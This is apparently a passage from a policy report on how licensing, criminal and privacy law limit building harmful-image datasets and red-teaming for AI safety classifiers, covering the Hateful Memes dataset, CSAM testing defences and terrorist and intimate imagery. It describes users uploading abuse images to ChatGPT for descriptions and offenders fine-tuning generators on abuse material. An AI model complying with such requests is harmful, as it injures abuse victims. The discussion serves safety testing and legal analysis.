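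Even if the team won all of those arguments, Getty Images' AI rules would still stop it. They define training broadly enough to include using a picture to evaluate an AI system, so a benchmark needs special permission too. The company also doesn't promise that the models in its pictures consented to machine learning. It introduced a release form covering AI and biometric data in March 2022 (Getty Images, 2022). Under its privacy terms for models, it uses their pictures to develop machine learning systems if they have signed a release for special categories of data. A model who signs that release hasn't necessarily agreed to appear in a racist meme.

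News photographs are more likely to show real violence, but the terms for them are stricter in other ways. Getty Images lets customers crop editorial pictures or adjust their technical quality but not otherwise alter them, so adding a hateful caption would break the agreement. Getty generally has no releases from the people shown. It can also tell a customer to delete a picture after a legal claim and to have distributors do the same. A benchmark team couldn't easily get every copy deleted once hundreds of researchers had downloaded its files.

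Paying for images already cleared for AI training may not provide harmful examples either. Getty Images' *Summary of Training Content* for one of its own models describes a set of images with full commercial releases that deliberately excludes public figures and harmful material. A developer could use such images as harmless examples, but would still need another source for the harmful ones.

### Hateful Memes: replacing the original pictures

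A stock-photo library can agree to non-standard terms with a particular customer. Facebook built the Hateful Memes dataset with Getty pictures, under a negotiated licence that allowed it to redistribute them for research. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* that they kept the captions of the original memes but replaced the pictures, because they didn't want to release memes whose creators were unknown.

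The researchers started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then removed memes that weren't in English, contained slurs, or broke other rules, such as those on nudity, self-harm and calls to violence, which left about 46,000 candidates.

Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) describes how annotators searched Getty for a picture that would preserve each candidate meme's meaning. For example, they could replace one desert photograph with another. If they found no suitable picture, they discarded the meme. That probably removed many memes about particular politicians, film scenes or cartoon characters, because a stock photograph of somebody else would change the joke.

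Other annotators rated the new memes for hatefulness. The team then tried to make harmless versions of the hateful ones by changing either the picture or the text. In a mild example that isn't in the dataset, the caption "love the way you smell today" is an insult over a picture of a skunk but harmless over a picture of roses. Pairing hateful memes with harmless versions prevents a model from doing well by reading only the caption.

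The finished dataset had 10,000 memes, each of which took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time, or about 4,500 hours in total. Half the memes in the test set were hateful. On that set, the best of the original models was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a model that used only the text and 84.7% for trained human annotators.

Even with the Getty agreement, Facebook AI gave access only to researchers who accepted its terms, which strictly limited sharing. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, published five years later, still directs readers to Facebook's licence. Researchers continue to use the dataset as a benchmark, including in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026).

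### How well the replacements match real memes

In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) tested whether models trained on Facebook's memes could recognise hate in memes from Pinterest. They collected 2,840 memes using search terms such as "sexist memes" for the hateful group and "wholesome" for the harmless one. They tested the models on a sample that matched Facebook's development set of 540 memes, 37% of which were hateful.

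Facebook supplies each meme's caption as text, but a moderation system normally has to read it from the picture. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested Facebook's memes with captions extracted by software. The table gives the F1 scores for models trained on Facebook's memes.

| Model | Facebook memes, supplied text | Facebook memes, extracted text | Pinterest memes, extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
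| Late Fusion (picture and text) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT (picture and text) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid (picture and text) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid (picture only) | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP with a simple classifier (picture only) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

Late Fusion lost 12 points between the first column and the last, and errors in reading the text caused about three of them. Those errors account for the whole drop for MMBT-Grid and Text BERT. CLIP, which was pretrained on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, did slightly better on the Pinterest memes than on Facebook's.

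The low scores call for some caution. A program that flagged every meme as hateful would score about 0.54 on a sample where 37% are hateful, and on Pinterest only CLIP beat that. The labels are also unreliable because they come from search terms, and a meme that someone tagged "offensive" may not meet Facebook's definition of hate speech.

The types of meme are stronger evidence of a mismatch. Kirk and colleagues estimated that 15% of the Pinterest memes were only text and 7% were screenshots, such as pictures of conversations. Facebook's dataset contains only traditional memes, with a caption over a picture. Faces appeared in about 72% of Facebook's memes, but in 52% of the hateful Pinterest memes and 39% of the harmless ones. Some of this difference may come from how Facebook selected memes and some from the stock photographs themselves.

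In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) found a much larger drop on memes from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They trained one of the leading models from Facebook's competition on Facebook's memes and tested it on 1,751 memes from 4chan. It caught only 24% of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 0.56, meaning it ranked a random hateful meme above a random harmless one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same type of model reached 0.99 when trained and tested on 4chan memes. A score that high suggests that the hateful and harmless 4chan memes were easy to tell apart, so the comparison may exaggerate how much worse a model performs when trained on Facebook's data.

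Neither experiment shows whether stock photographs caused the failures, because models trained on one set of real memes may also fail on another. Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) provide that comparison in *Text or Image?*, where they trained three types of model on each of three datasets: Facebook's, a set of real memes about Covid-19 and US politics called HarMeme, and a set of real memes about women called MAMI. The table shows the range of macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes.

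| Training memes | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Facebook memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (replaced pictures) | 0.41–0.57 | 0.49–0.60 | 0.62–0.66 |
| HarMeme (real) | 0.79–0.80 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.47–0.48 |
| MAMI (real) | 0.39–0.47 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.45–0.53 |

Models trained on Facebook's memes did far worse on real memes than models trained on real memes of the same kind, but better than models trained on real memes of a different kind. On HarMeme, for example, each type of model scored higher after training on Facebook's memes than after training on MAMI, although both training sets have about 10,000 memes. The broader range of subjects in Facebook's dataset may have helped. A change of subject can therefore lower scores at least as much as replacing the pictures.

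Aggarwal and colleagues also estimated that text accounted for 83% of the influence on the models' decisions, and concluded that the models could handle unfamiliar memes mainly because of the text. If so, keeping the original captions may have preserved much of what was useful. But the evidence is mixed. Jennifer and colleagues found pictures more informative than text, and CLIP performed best in the Pinterest test without using the captions.

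The gap is smaller in a more recent test that uses Facebook's memes differently. *SyRHM* (2026) describes a system that looks up similar labelled memes to help a model classify a new one. On Covid-19 memes, the system was right 68.9% of the time with examples from Facebook's dataset, 70.3% with examples from the Covid-19 collection itself, and 75.1%, its best result, with another set of real memes. *SyRHM* suggests that Facebook's dataset was less useful because only a small part of it is political, which is a problem of subject matter more than licensing.

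A direct test would be to train one model on the original memes and another on Facebook's versions of the same memes, then test both on new memes. None of these experiments did that, and outsiders can't because Facebook published only its own versions. Some newer datasets use original memes without replacing their pictures. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) presents 2,455 memes collected from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo. This approach keeps the pictures that people actually share, but it also means using pictures whose owners are unknown, which Facebook paid to avoid.

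## Child sexual abuse images: possession law and its few exceptions

The United States and the United Kingdom both punish possession of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and neither has a general exception for building safety datasets. A company that comes across such images may handle them to report them, but it can't collect them to train a guard model. The law on AI-generated CSAM is less uniform, mainly because the US Constitution protects some private possession of wholly fictional images.

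### What US federal law covers

Federal statutes still use the older term "child pornography". Section 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code, which contains most federal crimes, defines it as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that meets one of three conditions:

- its production involved a real person under 18
- it is a digital image that an ordinary viewer would take for a picture of a real minor
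- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part

The definition covers images of sexual acts and also images that show a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area, which courts judge from features such as the pose and setting. Most medical photographs and family pictures of children in the bath fall outside it. But annotators who sorted borderline pictures would have to apply a test that lawyers argue over, and could be committing a criminal offence by possessing any that met it.

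The table gives the main offences and the prison terms for someone with no relevant earlier conviction.

| Conduct | Section | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Using a real minor to produce images | 2251 | 15 to 30 years |
| Receiving or distributing CSAM | 2252 and 2252A | 5 to 20 years |
| Possessing CSAM | 2252 and 2252A | Up to 10 years, or 20 if a child shown is under 12 or prepubescent |
| Altering a picture of an identifiable minor in order to distribute it | 2252A | Up to 15 years |
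| Producing, receiving or distributing obscene images of minors, including drawings | 1466A | 5 to 20 years |
| Possessing such obscene images | 1466A | As for possessing CSAM |

These offences require knowledge, so a team that unknowingly downloads an illegal picture among millions of others has not committed the possession offence. Once somebody recognises the picture, the team can no longer rely on not knowing. Section 2252A then offers a narrow defence to a person who promptly destroys the images or reports them to law enforcement, without showing them to anyone else. The defence applies only to fewer than three images, so a team that finds three in a web scrape cannot use it.

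Good intentions don't create an exception. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a journalist convicted of sending and receiving CSAM said he had done so to research a story. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave him no defence. Even in criminal trials, Congress requires courts to refuse the defence team its own copies if the government makes the images reasonably available for inspection at a government facility.

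### Wholly fictional images

The Supreme Court allows bans on CSAM because making it harms a real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. The government had argued that virtual images could encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people for real ones. The Court found neither argument sufficient when no child was used to make the image. It left in place the separate ban on altered pictures of identifiable children.

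Congress responded in 2003 by adopting the present wording about images that look real and adding section 1466A. A person charged under section 2252A with possessing a realistic image can defend the case by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce it, unless the image shows an identifiable child. Section 1466A has no such defence and applies even if the minor depicted doesn't exist. Most of its provisions cover only obscene images, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Courts treat a work as obscene if it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

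*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) complicates this approach because it gave people a right to possess obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for CSAM showing real children, but the Supreme Court has never extended that exception to images of fictional children.

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied these cases to AI-generated images. Prosecutors alleged that Anderegg had used Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children and had sent some to a minor. They conceded that the images in the charges did not depict any actual child. On 25 August 2026 the court unanimously upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing the images at home. The judges expressed concern about legal distinctions drawn before such software existed, but considered themselves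 bound by *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*.

Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor. So a picture can be legal to keep at home but illegal to make. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, decided in 2025, another appeals court rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children. The two rulings are compatible because *Stanley* protects possessing the material at home but not receiving it.

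*Anderegg* binds lower federal courts only in those three states. The government ordinarily had until 23 November 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, but an extension or a request for the appeals court to rehear it would move that deadline. One of the appeals judges wrote separately that courts would benefit from more guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (2026) also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

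The decision gives AI developers almost no protection, because a company's servers are not a private home and a company that generates images to test a model is producing them. Developers also can't be sure that an output is wholly fictional, because a model may reproduce the features of a real child from its training data.

### What a company may do with images it finds

Section 2258A requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM once they know about it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit that passes them to police. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material.

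The provider must preserve what it reported for one year in a secure place, give as few employees as possible access to it, and permanently destroy the images if law enforcement asks. Section 2258B protects the provider from most civil claims and criminal charges that arise from reporting or preserving the material, unless the provider acts with malice, reckless disregard or a purpose unrelated to those duties.

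If a company that runs a chat assistant finds that a user has uploaded an illegal picture, employees may look at it as far as necessary to report it, and the company may keep it for the required year. Copying it into a training folder for a guard model is not part of either duty. The 2024 law that introduced the one-year period allows longer voluntary preservation to reduce or prevent the spread of online child sexual exploitation. However, the provision refers only to preserving reported material and doesn't authorise new uses, so a company that relied on it by arguing that training a detector serves that purpose would be taking a serious risk. The provision certainly doesn't allow a company to acquire more images or share them with other researchers.

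A university laboratory usually isn't a service provider of the kind these sections cover, so it has neither a provider's duty to report nor a provider's legal protection. If the laboratory finds illegal images in a dataset downloaded from the web, it has to rely on the defence for fewer than three images or on prosecutors' discretion.

The reporting law's protections apply to material that a provider discovers, so they do not cover making new images, including those that a company's own staff ask a model to produce.

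### How the law affects testing

Developers want to know whether an image generator will produce CSAM and whether a chat assistant will recognise it in an upload. They usually answer such questions by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. But OpenAI states in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that US law makes it illegal to red team models with CSAM, "even simulated", and that this makes its safeguards harder to test.

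That summary is fair as practical guidance for a company, but the law on simulated images is less absolute. A tester could argue that images made for a safety evaluation have scientific value and are therefore not obscene. But courts normally examine the work itself, and a sexual image of a child doesn't gain scientific content because a researcher requested it. Few companies would risk their employees going to prison on that argument. Section 1466A also covers attempts, so a tester may be criminally liable even if the model refuses every request.

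The difficulty extends to systems that only read images. OpenAI reports that some users have uploaded CSAM to ChatGPT and asked for detailed descriptions of it. To measure how often a vision-language model complies, a tester would need to show it illegal pictures. OpenAI instead screens uploads with hash matching and a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn. These tools can block many such requests, but they don't show how the model behaves when an image gets past them.

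British developers face a similar problem. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, says most companies have had to use "indirect and imperfect methods". For example, experiments on lawful proxy concepts can suggest that a model is dangerous, but they can't measure how often it would produce the illegal material.

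A direct test would support stronger conclusions. If the model failed on none of 300 independent prompts, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts was below about 1%. They still wouldn't know how it would respond to attacks they hadn't tried.

### UK law before the testing defence

British law treats realistic AI-generated images much like photographs. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Possessing certain non-photographic images of children, such as drawings, is a separate offence. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that the constitutional reasoning behind *Anderegg* has no real counterpart in the UK.

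A person charged only with possession can try to prove a legitimate reason for having the image. In *Atkins v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the court accepted that genuine research might count but said that judges should treat the claim with scepticism. The defence is of little use to a dataset maker because courts regard downloading an image as "making" a copy, and the making offence has no general defence of legitimate reason. Its specific defences cover people acting to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence services, and the communications regulator Ofcom. AISI's statement that creating or possessing CSAM is illegal "in all contexts" is therefore slightly too strong, but an AI company can't safely assume that its own testing counts as crime prevention.

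### The new offence for image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating sexual abuse images of children. The definition of "thing" includes programs, electronic information and online services, so it can cover a model's files. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act creates equivalent offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

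The offence targets models that someone has modified for abuse. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that offenders have further trained ordinary models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The Act's wording gives developers some support, because a general image generator is not "made or adapted" for child sexual abuse material merely because a user can misuse it.

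A person can defend a possession charge by proving that they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person also has a defence to charges of possession or supply if they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. There are also defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and Ofcom. None of these is written for independent researchers who obtain such a model to study it, so they would need the separate testing defence.

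The offence was still not in force in late August 2026, and ministers had not set a start date. It is uncertain whether they had set one by December.

### The UK testing defence

Section 111 of the Act lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, create defences for authorised testers by regulation. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence under it until ministers write the regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the Secretary of State then authorises that tester. It is uncertain whether any regulations existed by December 2026.

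Testers can come from inside or outside government. AISI expects a small number of authorisations, for organisations such as AI developers and charities. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says the Secretary of State could also authorise officials in the Home Office or another department. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations.

The regulations can set conditions for an authorisation, charge fees to cover costs, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking a condition an offence, punishable only by a fine. A tester who went beyond the authorised work could presumably still be prosecuted for the underlying image offence, because the defence would no longer apply. AISI and the Home Office plan to work with outside experts to design the safeguards, including measures to prevent leaks and protect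 researchers' wellbeing.

An earlier version of the power dealt only with CSAM. The government replaced it in November 2025 with one that covers several other kinds of material:

- extreme pornography, including some images of strangulation
- intimate images of adults that someone shares without consent, or creates with software
- obscene publications and indecent messages
- advice on abusing children, which Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, says includes grooming techniques

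The list doesn't include terrorist material or hate speech. It also omits two pornography offences that the same Act creates, one concerning sex between relatives and the other concerning performers who pretend to be under 16. Ministers can add offences to the list through further regulations.

### Testing is covered, but training probably isn't

The Act limits the permitted activities to those carried out in the course of, or in connection with, testing whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to create such material or help create it. An authorised company could therefore ask its image generator for illegal content and examine the output.

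The definition probably doesn't cover training a guard model on the results, because the company would no longer be finding out what the generator can do. Testing whether a guard model recognises existing CSAM is also hard to fit into the definition, since a classifier creates no images. The words "in connection with" might cover a classifier that scores the generator's outputs during an authorised test, but they don't obviously cover a permanent benchmark.

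The provisions also don't specify how long testers may keep images. The earlier version of the power mentioned "the retention of information", but the final version does not. The omission may not be deliberate, because the memorandum describes the new power as an expansion of the old one. Regulations could allow testers to keep images briefly, for example to check a disputed result, but storing them for later training would be hard to justify as testing.

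| Activity | US federal law | UK law without authorisation | UK law with a testing authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an image discovered on a service | Required and protected for providers | Specific defences may apply | No change |
| Asking a generator for test images | No exception | No general exception | Covered, subject to conditions |
| Testing whether a guard model recognises CSAM | No exception | No general exception | Probably not covered |
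| Keeping images to train a guard model | No clear exception | No general exception | Probably not covered |
| Publishing images in a benchmark | Illegal | Illegal | Not covered |

### Proposals for a US safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, has proposed a federal safe harbour that would shield developers from liability when they red team their models for CSAM in good faith. It would address the problem OpenAI describes, but Congress would have to decide who qualifies, whether the protection covers existing images as well as generated ones, and how soon testers must delete the images.

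Congress would also need to deal with state law, because most states have their own offences covering AI-generated CSAM and could still prosecute a company that had only federal protection. OpenAI supports a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would protect responsible reporting and proactive work to detect, classify and reduce harmful AI-generated content. But New York can't exempt anyone from federal law, so a company that generated an obscene image of a child there could still face a federal charge.

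The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a federal bill that Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM, following voluntary federal guidance, and would give them limited protection from liability. That would help a team that finds illegal images in a web scrape. As introduced, the bill did not give developers general permission to create test images.

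### The European Union

EU countries base their offences on a 2011 directive that requires them to punish producing, distributing and possessing CSAM when done "without right". The directive also covers realistic images of children who don't exist, but a country may exempt images that someone makes and keeps solely for private use, if no pictures of real children were used to make them and there is no risk of distribution.

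The phrase "without right" allows exceptions. The directive's introduction mentions medical and scientific purposes, but each country decides whether to provide a defence. German law, for example, exempts acts that serve only to fulfil state tasks, tasks under an agreement with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. A German laboratory with such an agreement might be able to work on illegal images, but the agreement wouldn't protect a partner in another country who received copies.

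The European Commission proposed a stricter replacement for the 2011 directive in February 2024. In June 2025 the European Parliament backed a version that would also criminalise AI systems designed or adapted mainly for producing CSAM. The 2011 directive has no EU-wide authorisation scheme for testers like the one planned in the UK.

### The dispute over testing exceptions

Supporters of an exception argue that the present law protects children but also leaves them exposed. Developers can release an image generator without testing it for CSAM, but employees who test it directly risk prosecution. The UK government says this prevents developers from finding out when safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. Its factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase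 in the factsheet implies that there were only 13 the year before. This rise makes the problem urgent, but it isn't clear from the figures how many videos came from models that better testing would have fixed. Offenders can also modify some models after release.

The stakes for survivors depend on the kind of test. A picture of real abuse records a crime against someone who may still be alive, and each new viewer further invades that person's privacy. That is a strong objection to letting many companies store such pictures to test or train classifiers. Some survivors may still want their images used to find other copies, and a law requiring consent could respect that choice, but investigators have never identified many of the victims.

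This objection has less force for image generators, because testing them doesn't require a store of real abuse pictures, but it still applies because generated images can show real people. The factsheet describes a web page linking to modified models that imitated 128 different named victims. Regulations could forbid testers to request the likeness of any real person, but that wouldn't prevent unintended resemblances.

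A safe harbour for testers could also affect victims' compensation. US law lets victims of CSAM offences sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. If Congress protected testers from civil claims as well as prosecution, a survivor whose image leaked from a careless company might receive nothing. Congress could avoid this by protecting testers from prosecution alone, or by withdrawing protection from those who break security rules, but companies might then decide that testing was still too risky.

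Critics also worry that offenders could use an exception as cover. A person with a sexual interest in children might seek work as a tester, or claim after an arrest to have been doing research. Requiring approval in advance guards against false claims far better than a general good-faith defence, because police can check whether the person was on the approved list. Guarding against offenders who seek testing jobs requires vetting, supervision, and automated tests that limit how many people see the images. However, independent researchers may not qualify under strict approval rules, which leaves large developers to test their own products.

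Even a well-designed exception permits testing without requiring it. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the UK government to go further, and that the children's charity NSPCC argued developers should have a duty to use the new power. A company that expects bad results has a reason not to apply for authorisation, since a failed test would leave it with a known problem to fix.

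In the US, requiring a company to search users' files could make it an agent of the government, which would bring in constitutional limits on searches and might endanger prosecutions. This objection is much weaker against requiring a company to test its own model, because the test wouldn't involve searching anyone's files. However, a legislature can't reasonably require a test until it has made the test legal.

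AISI notes that compulsory testing before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people can download and run on their own computers. A developer could test the original version thoroughly but would have no control over what somebody later trained it to do.

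## Terrorist, intimate, extreme and hateful images: rules that differ by country

Most other harmful images are easier to hold lawfully than CSAM. Criminal law usually punishes sharing them, and only some countries also criminalize possessing certain types. Exceptions for research also vary, so a researcher in California may be free to publish an image that a colleague in London could go to prison for.

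### Terrorist material

UK law treats terrorist instructions more strictly than propaganda. *Terrorism Act 2000, Section 58* (2000) makes it an offence to collect, possess or view online information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The offence covers photographs, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the information must offer practical help, so a weapon-building diagram could qualify but a poster that only praises an attack would not.

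A person charged under section 58 has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse, and the Act names academic research as one. A company that trains a guard model would have to argue that its work is academic research or another reasonable excuse. The Act's list of excuses is open-ended, so the argument is possible but uncertain.

Sharing this material is riskier. *Terrorism Act 2006, Section 2* (2006) covers publications, including pictures and videos, that encourage terrorism or give terrorists practical help. Distributing one is an offence if the person intends to encourage or assist terrorism, or is reckless about doing so. Possessing one in order to distribute it can also be an offence. The section has no research exception, and its defence for people who clearly don't endorse the material covers only encouragement, not instructions. It also applies to anyone who provides a service that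 lets others obtain the material, so publishing links instead of images may not avoid it.

Courts must consider the circumstances and the likely audience when they decide whether something is a terrorist publication. A labelled image sent to five approved researchers is therefore much less likely to qualify than the same image on an open download page.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) covers online hosting, not possession, and lets national authorities order a hosting company to remove terrorist content within an hour. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, explains that the regulation applies only to content available to a potentially unlimited number of people, so it doesn't cover a private research folder. Material made public for research, education or journalism doesn't count as terrorist content if an assessment finds that this is its real purpose. EU countries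 also have their own criminal offences.

New Zealand bans possession of some terrorist material. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed part of the attack online. The Chief Censor classified the full video as "objectionable", which made it a crime to possess or distribute it. Knowingly possessing it carries up to 10 years in prison. Researchers can apply to the censor's office for an exemption, but they need the exemption before they obtain the video.

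In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects possession and publication of terrorist propaganda. Working for or in coordination with a designated terrorist organisation is a crime, but an independent research team does neither.

### Non-consensual intimate imagery

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) online, but doesn't ban possessing them. It covers real pictures and realistic fakes of identifiable people. For images of adults, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and the maximum sentence is two years.

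The Act exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith for a "legitimate medical, scientific, or education purpose". Researchers could rely on this exception if they sent images to a partner laboratory under strict controls. An open download would be harder to defend as reasonable, because the team couldn't know who would use the images. The people shown may also be able to sue under a separate federal law from 2022, which lets them claim $150,000 over the disclosure of real images. Its exceptions include medical education but not research in general.

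Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This duty applies to sites that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, which could include a dataset host. *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) notes that there is no minimum platform size. The scientific exception applies to the Act's criminal provisions, not to the removal duty, so a host might have to delete an image that a researcher had published lawfully.

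In England and Wales, *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 188* (2023) made it an offence to share a real or fake intimate picture of someone without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. "Sharing" includes showing the picture to one other person. A researcher who downloads an image and studies it alone has not shared it, but would share it by giving it to an annotator. The basic offence has a defence of reasonable excuse, but the Act doesn't specify whether research qualifies.

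Since February 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 138* (2025) has made it a separate offence to create a fake intimate image of a real adult without consent, or to request one, even if no image results. A developer in London who uses a real person's name in such a request to test whether an image generator refuses could therefore break the law. The developer could argue that they had a reasonable excuse, and the planned testing defence would protect authorised testers. Testing with volunteers who have agreed to the requests and images would be simpler.

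*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Schedule 13* adds offences of taking intimate pictures without consent and of copying pictures that someone sent for temporary viewing. The copying offence applies only to the person who received the picture from its subject, so it doesn't cover a researcher who downloads a leaked copy. Neither offence was in force in July 2026.

German law can indirectly ban possession of intimate images. Section 201a of the criminal code bans using a picture taken without permission in a home or similar private space, if it violates the subject's most intimate privacy. Using a picture can include storing or copying it. The section's research exception doesn't cover these pictures. A 2024 EU directive also requires member countries, by June 2027, to criminalise making intimate images public without consent.

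### Extreme pornography

The UK bans possession of extreme pornography. In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 covers explicit, realistic pornographic images of acts such as rape, bestiality and life-threatening violence. Proving a legitimate reason for possession is a defence, but the Act doesn't list research as one. Stills from films that the British Board of Film Classification has approved are generally exempt, unless someone extracted them for sexual arousal.

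The *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) creates further offences, including one for pornographic images of strangulation. Possessing such an image will carry up to two years in prison, and publishing it up to five. Publishing includes giving the image to a single person, such as an annotator. The publisher has a defence if there was a legitimate reason for giving the image to those particular recipients. This is easier to show for a few vetted researchers than for an open download. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

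In the United States, people have the right to possess such images of adults at home, even if the images are obscene, but federal law prohibits distributing obscene ones online.

### Animal cruelty

Section 48 of Title 18 of the US Code bans making and distributing "animal crush videos", but not possessing them. The term covers obscene images, including photographs, that show extreme cruelty to live animals, such as crushing, burning or drowning. The maximum sentence is seven years.

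The Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on depictions of animal cruelty in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) because it could have covered lawful material such as hunting videos. Congress then limited the law to obscene images. An ordinary photograph of a neglected or injured dog falls outside it, so a dataset like LlavaGuard's can include many examples of animal cruelty without violating it.

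Section 48 exempts pictures of scientific experiments on animals but has no exception for research on crush videos. It also allows people to share crush videos in good faith with police, or with someone whose sole purpose is to decide whether to refer them to police. Sending them to annotators to train a guard model doesn't fit either purpose.

### Nazi symbols and hateful images

Section 86a of Germany's criminal code bans distributing or publicly using the symbols of Nazi and other banned organisations, such as the swastika, with a maximum sentence of three years. Private possession is legal, but producing or stocking images to distribute them is not. The ban exempts use for research, teaching, art, civic education or reporting. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the ban also doesn't cover symbols shown in a clearly anti-Nazi way, such as a crossed-out swastika.

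A German team can therefore collect swastika memes to train a classifier, and it can probably share them with other researchers. But an open gallery of Nazi memes doesn't count as research just because it is labelled a dataset. Images of violence may be harder to publish than symbols. Section 131 bans distributing images that glorify cruel violence against people, and its exception covers reporting on current events and history but doesn't mention research. This could rule out publishing stills from an execution video.

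In the UK, the Public Order Act 1986 makes it an offence to distribute threatening, abusive or insulting material that is intended or likely to stir up racial hatred, or to possess it for that purpose. The UK doesn't ban Nazi symbols as such. The Act has no research exception, but a dataset with controlled access is unlikely to stir up hatred. US law protects most hateful images, with exceptions such as genuine threats.

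### Privacy in self-harm, medical and victim photographs

Photographs of self-harm, medical conditions and crime victims are usually legal to possess under criminal law. In the EU and UK, data protection law is often the tighter limit. Besides the usual legal ground, the GDPR requires a further condition if a picture reveals sensitive information about an identifiable person's health, sex life, religion or similar matters. A picture of self-harm scars on a recognisable person would need both. A dataset maker has three main options for the further condition:

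- **Explicit consent:** The person agrees to a specific use and can later withdraw. A patient who allowed a hospital to use a photograph for teaching hasn't agreed to its appearance in a public AI benchmark. Withdrawal is also hard to honour once others have downloaded the picture.
- **Research in the public interest:** National law can allow research without consent if the team has safeguards, such as removing names and limiting access. The team should be able to explain why it needs real pictures and why blurring the faces wouldn't work.
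- **Information the person clearly made public:** A selfie that someone posted on an open account may qualify. A leaked photograph doesn't, and a post in a support group probably doesn't either.

The research option suits private training much better than publication. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if their interests substantially outweigh those of the person the data describes. They need consent to publish personal data unless publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary history. The UK's research condition also requires the work to be in the public interest and excludes work likely to cause the person substantial damage or distress.

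The GDPR protects only living people, so it doesn't cover a photograph of someone who has died unless the picture also identifies a living person. German law requires relatives' consent to publish most portraits for ten years after the subject's death. The United States has no equivalent general law, although federal privacy rules restrict what hospitals can release.

### Consent in published nudity datasets

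In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images and found that none discussed the consent of the people shown. More than half of the papers printed nude images as examples, sometimes with uncensored faces, and five released their datasets publicly.

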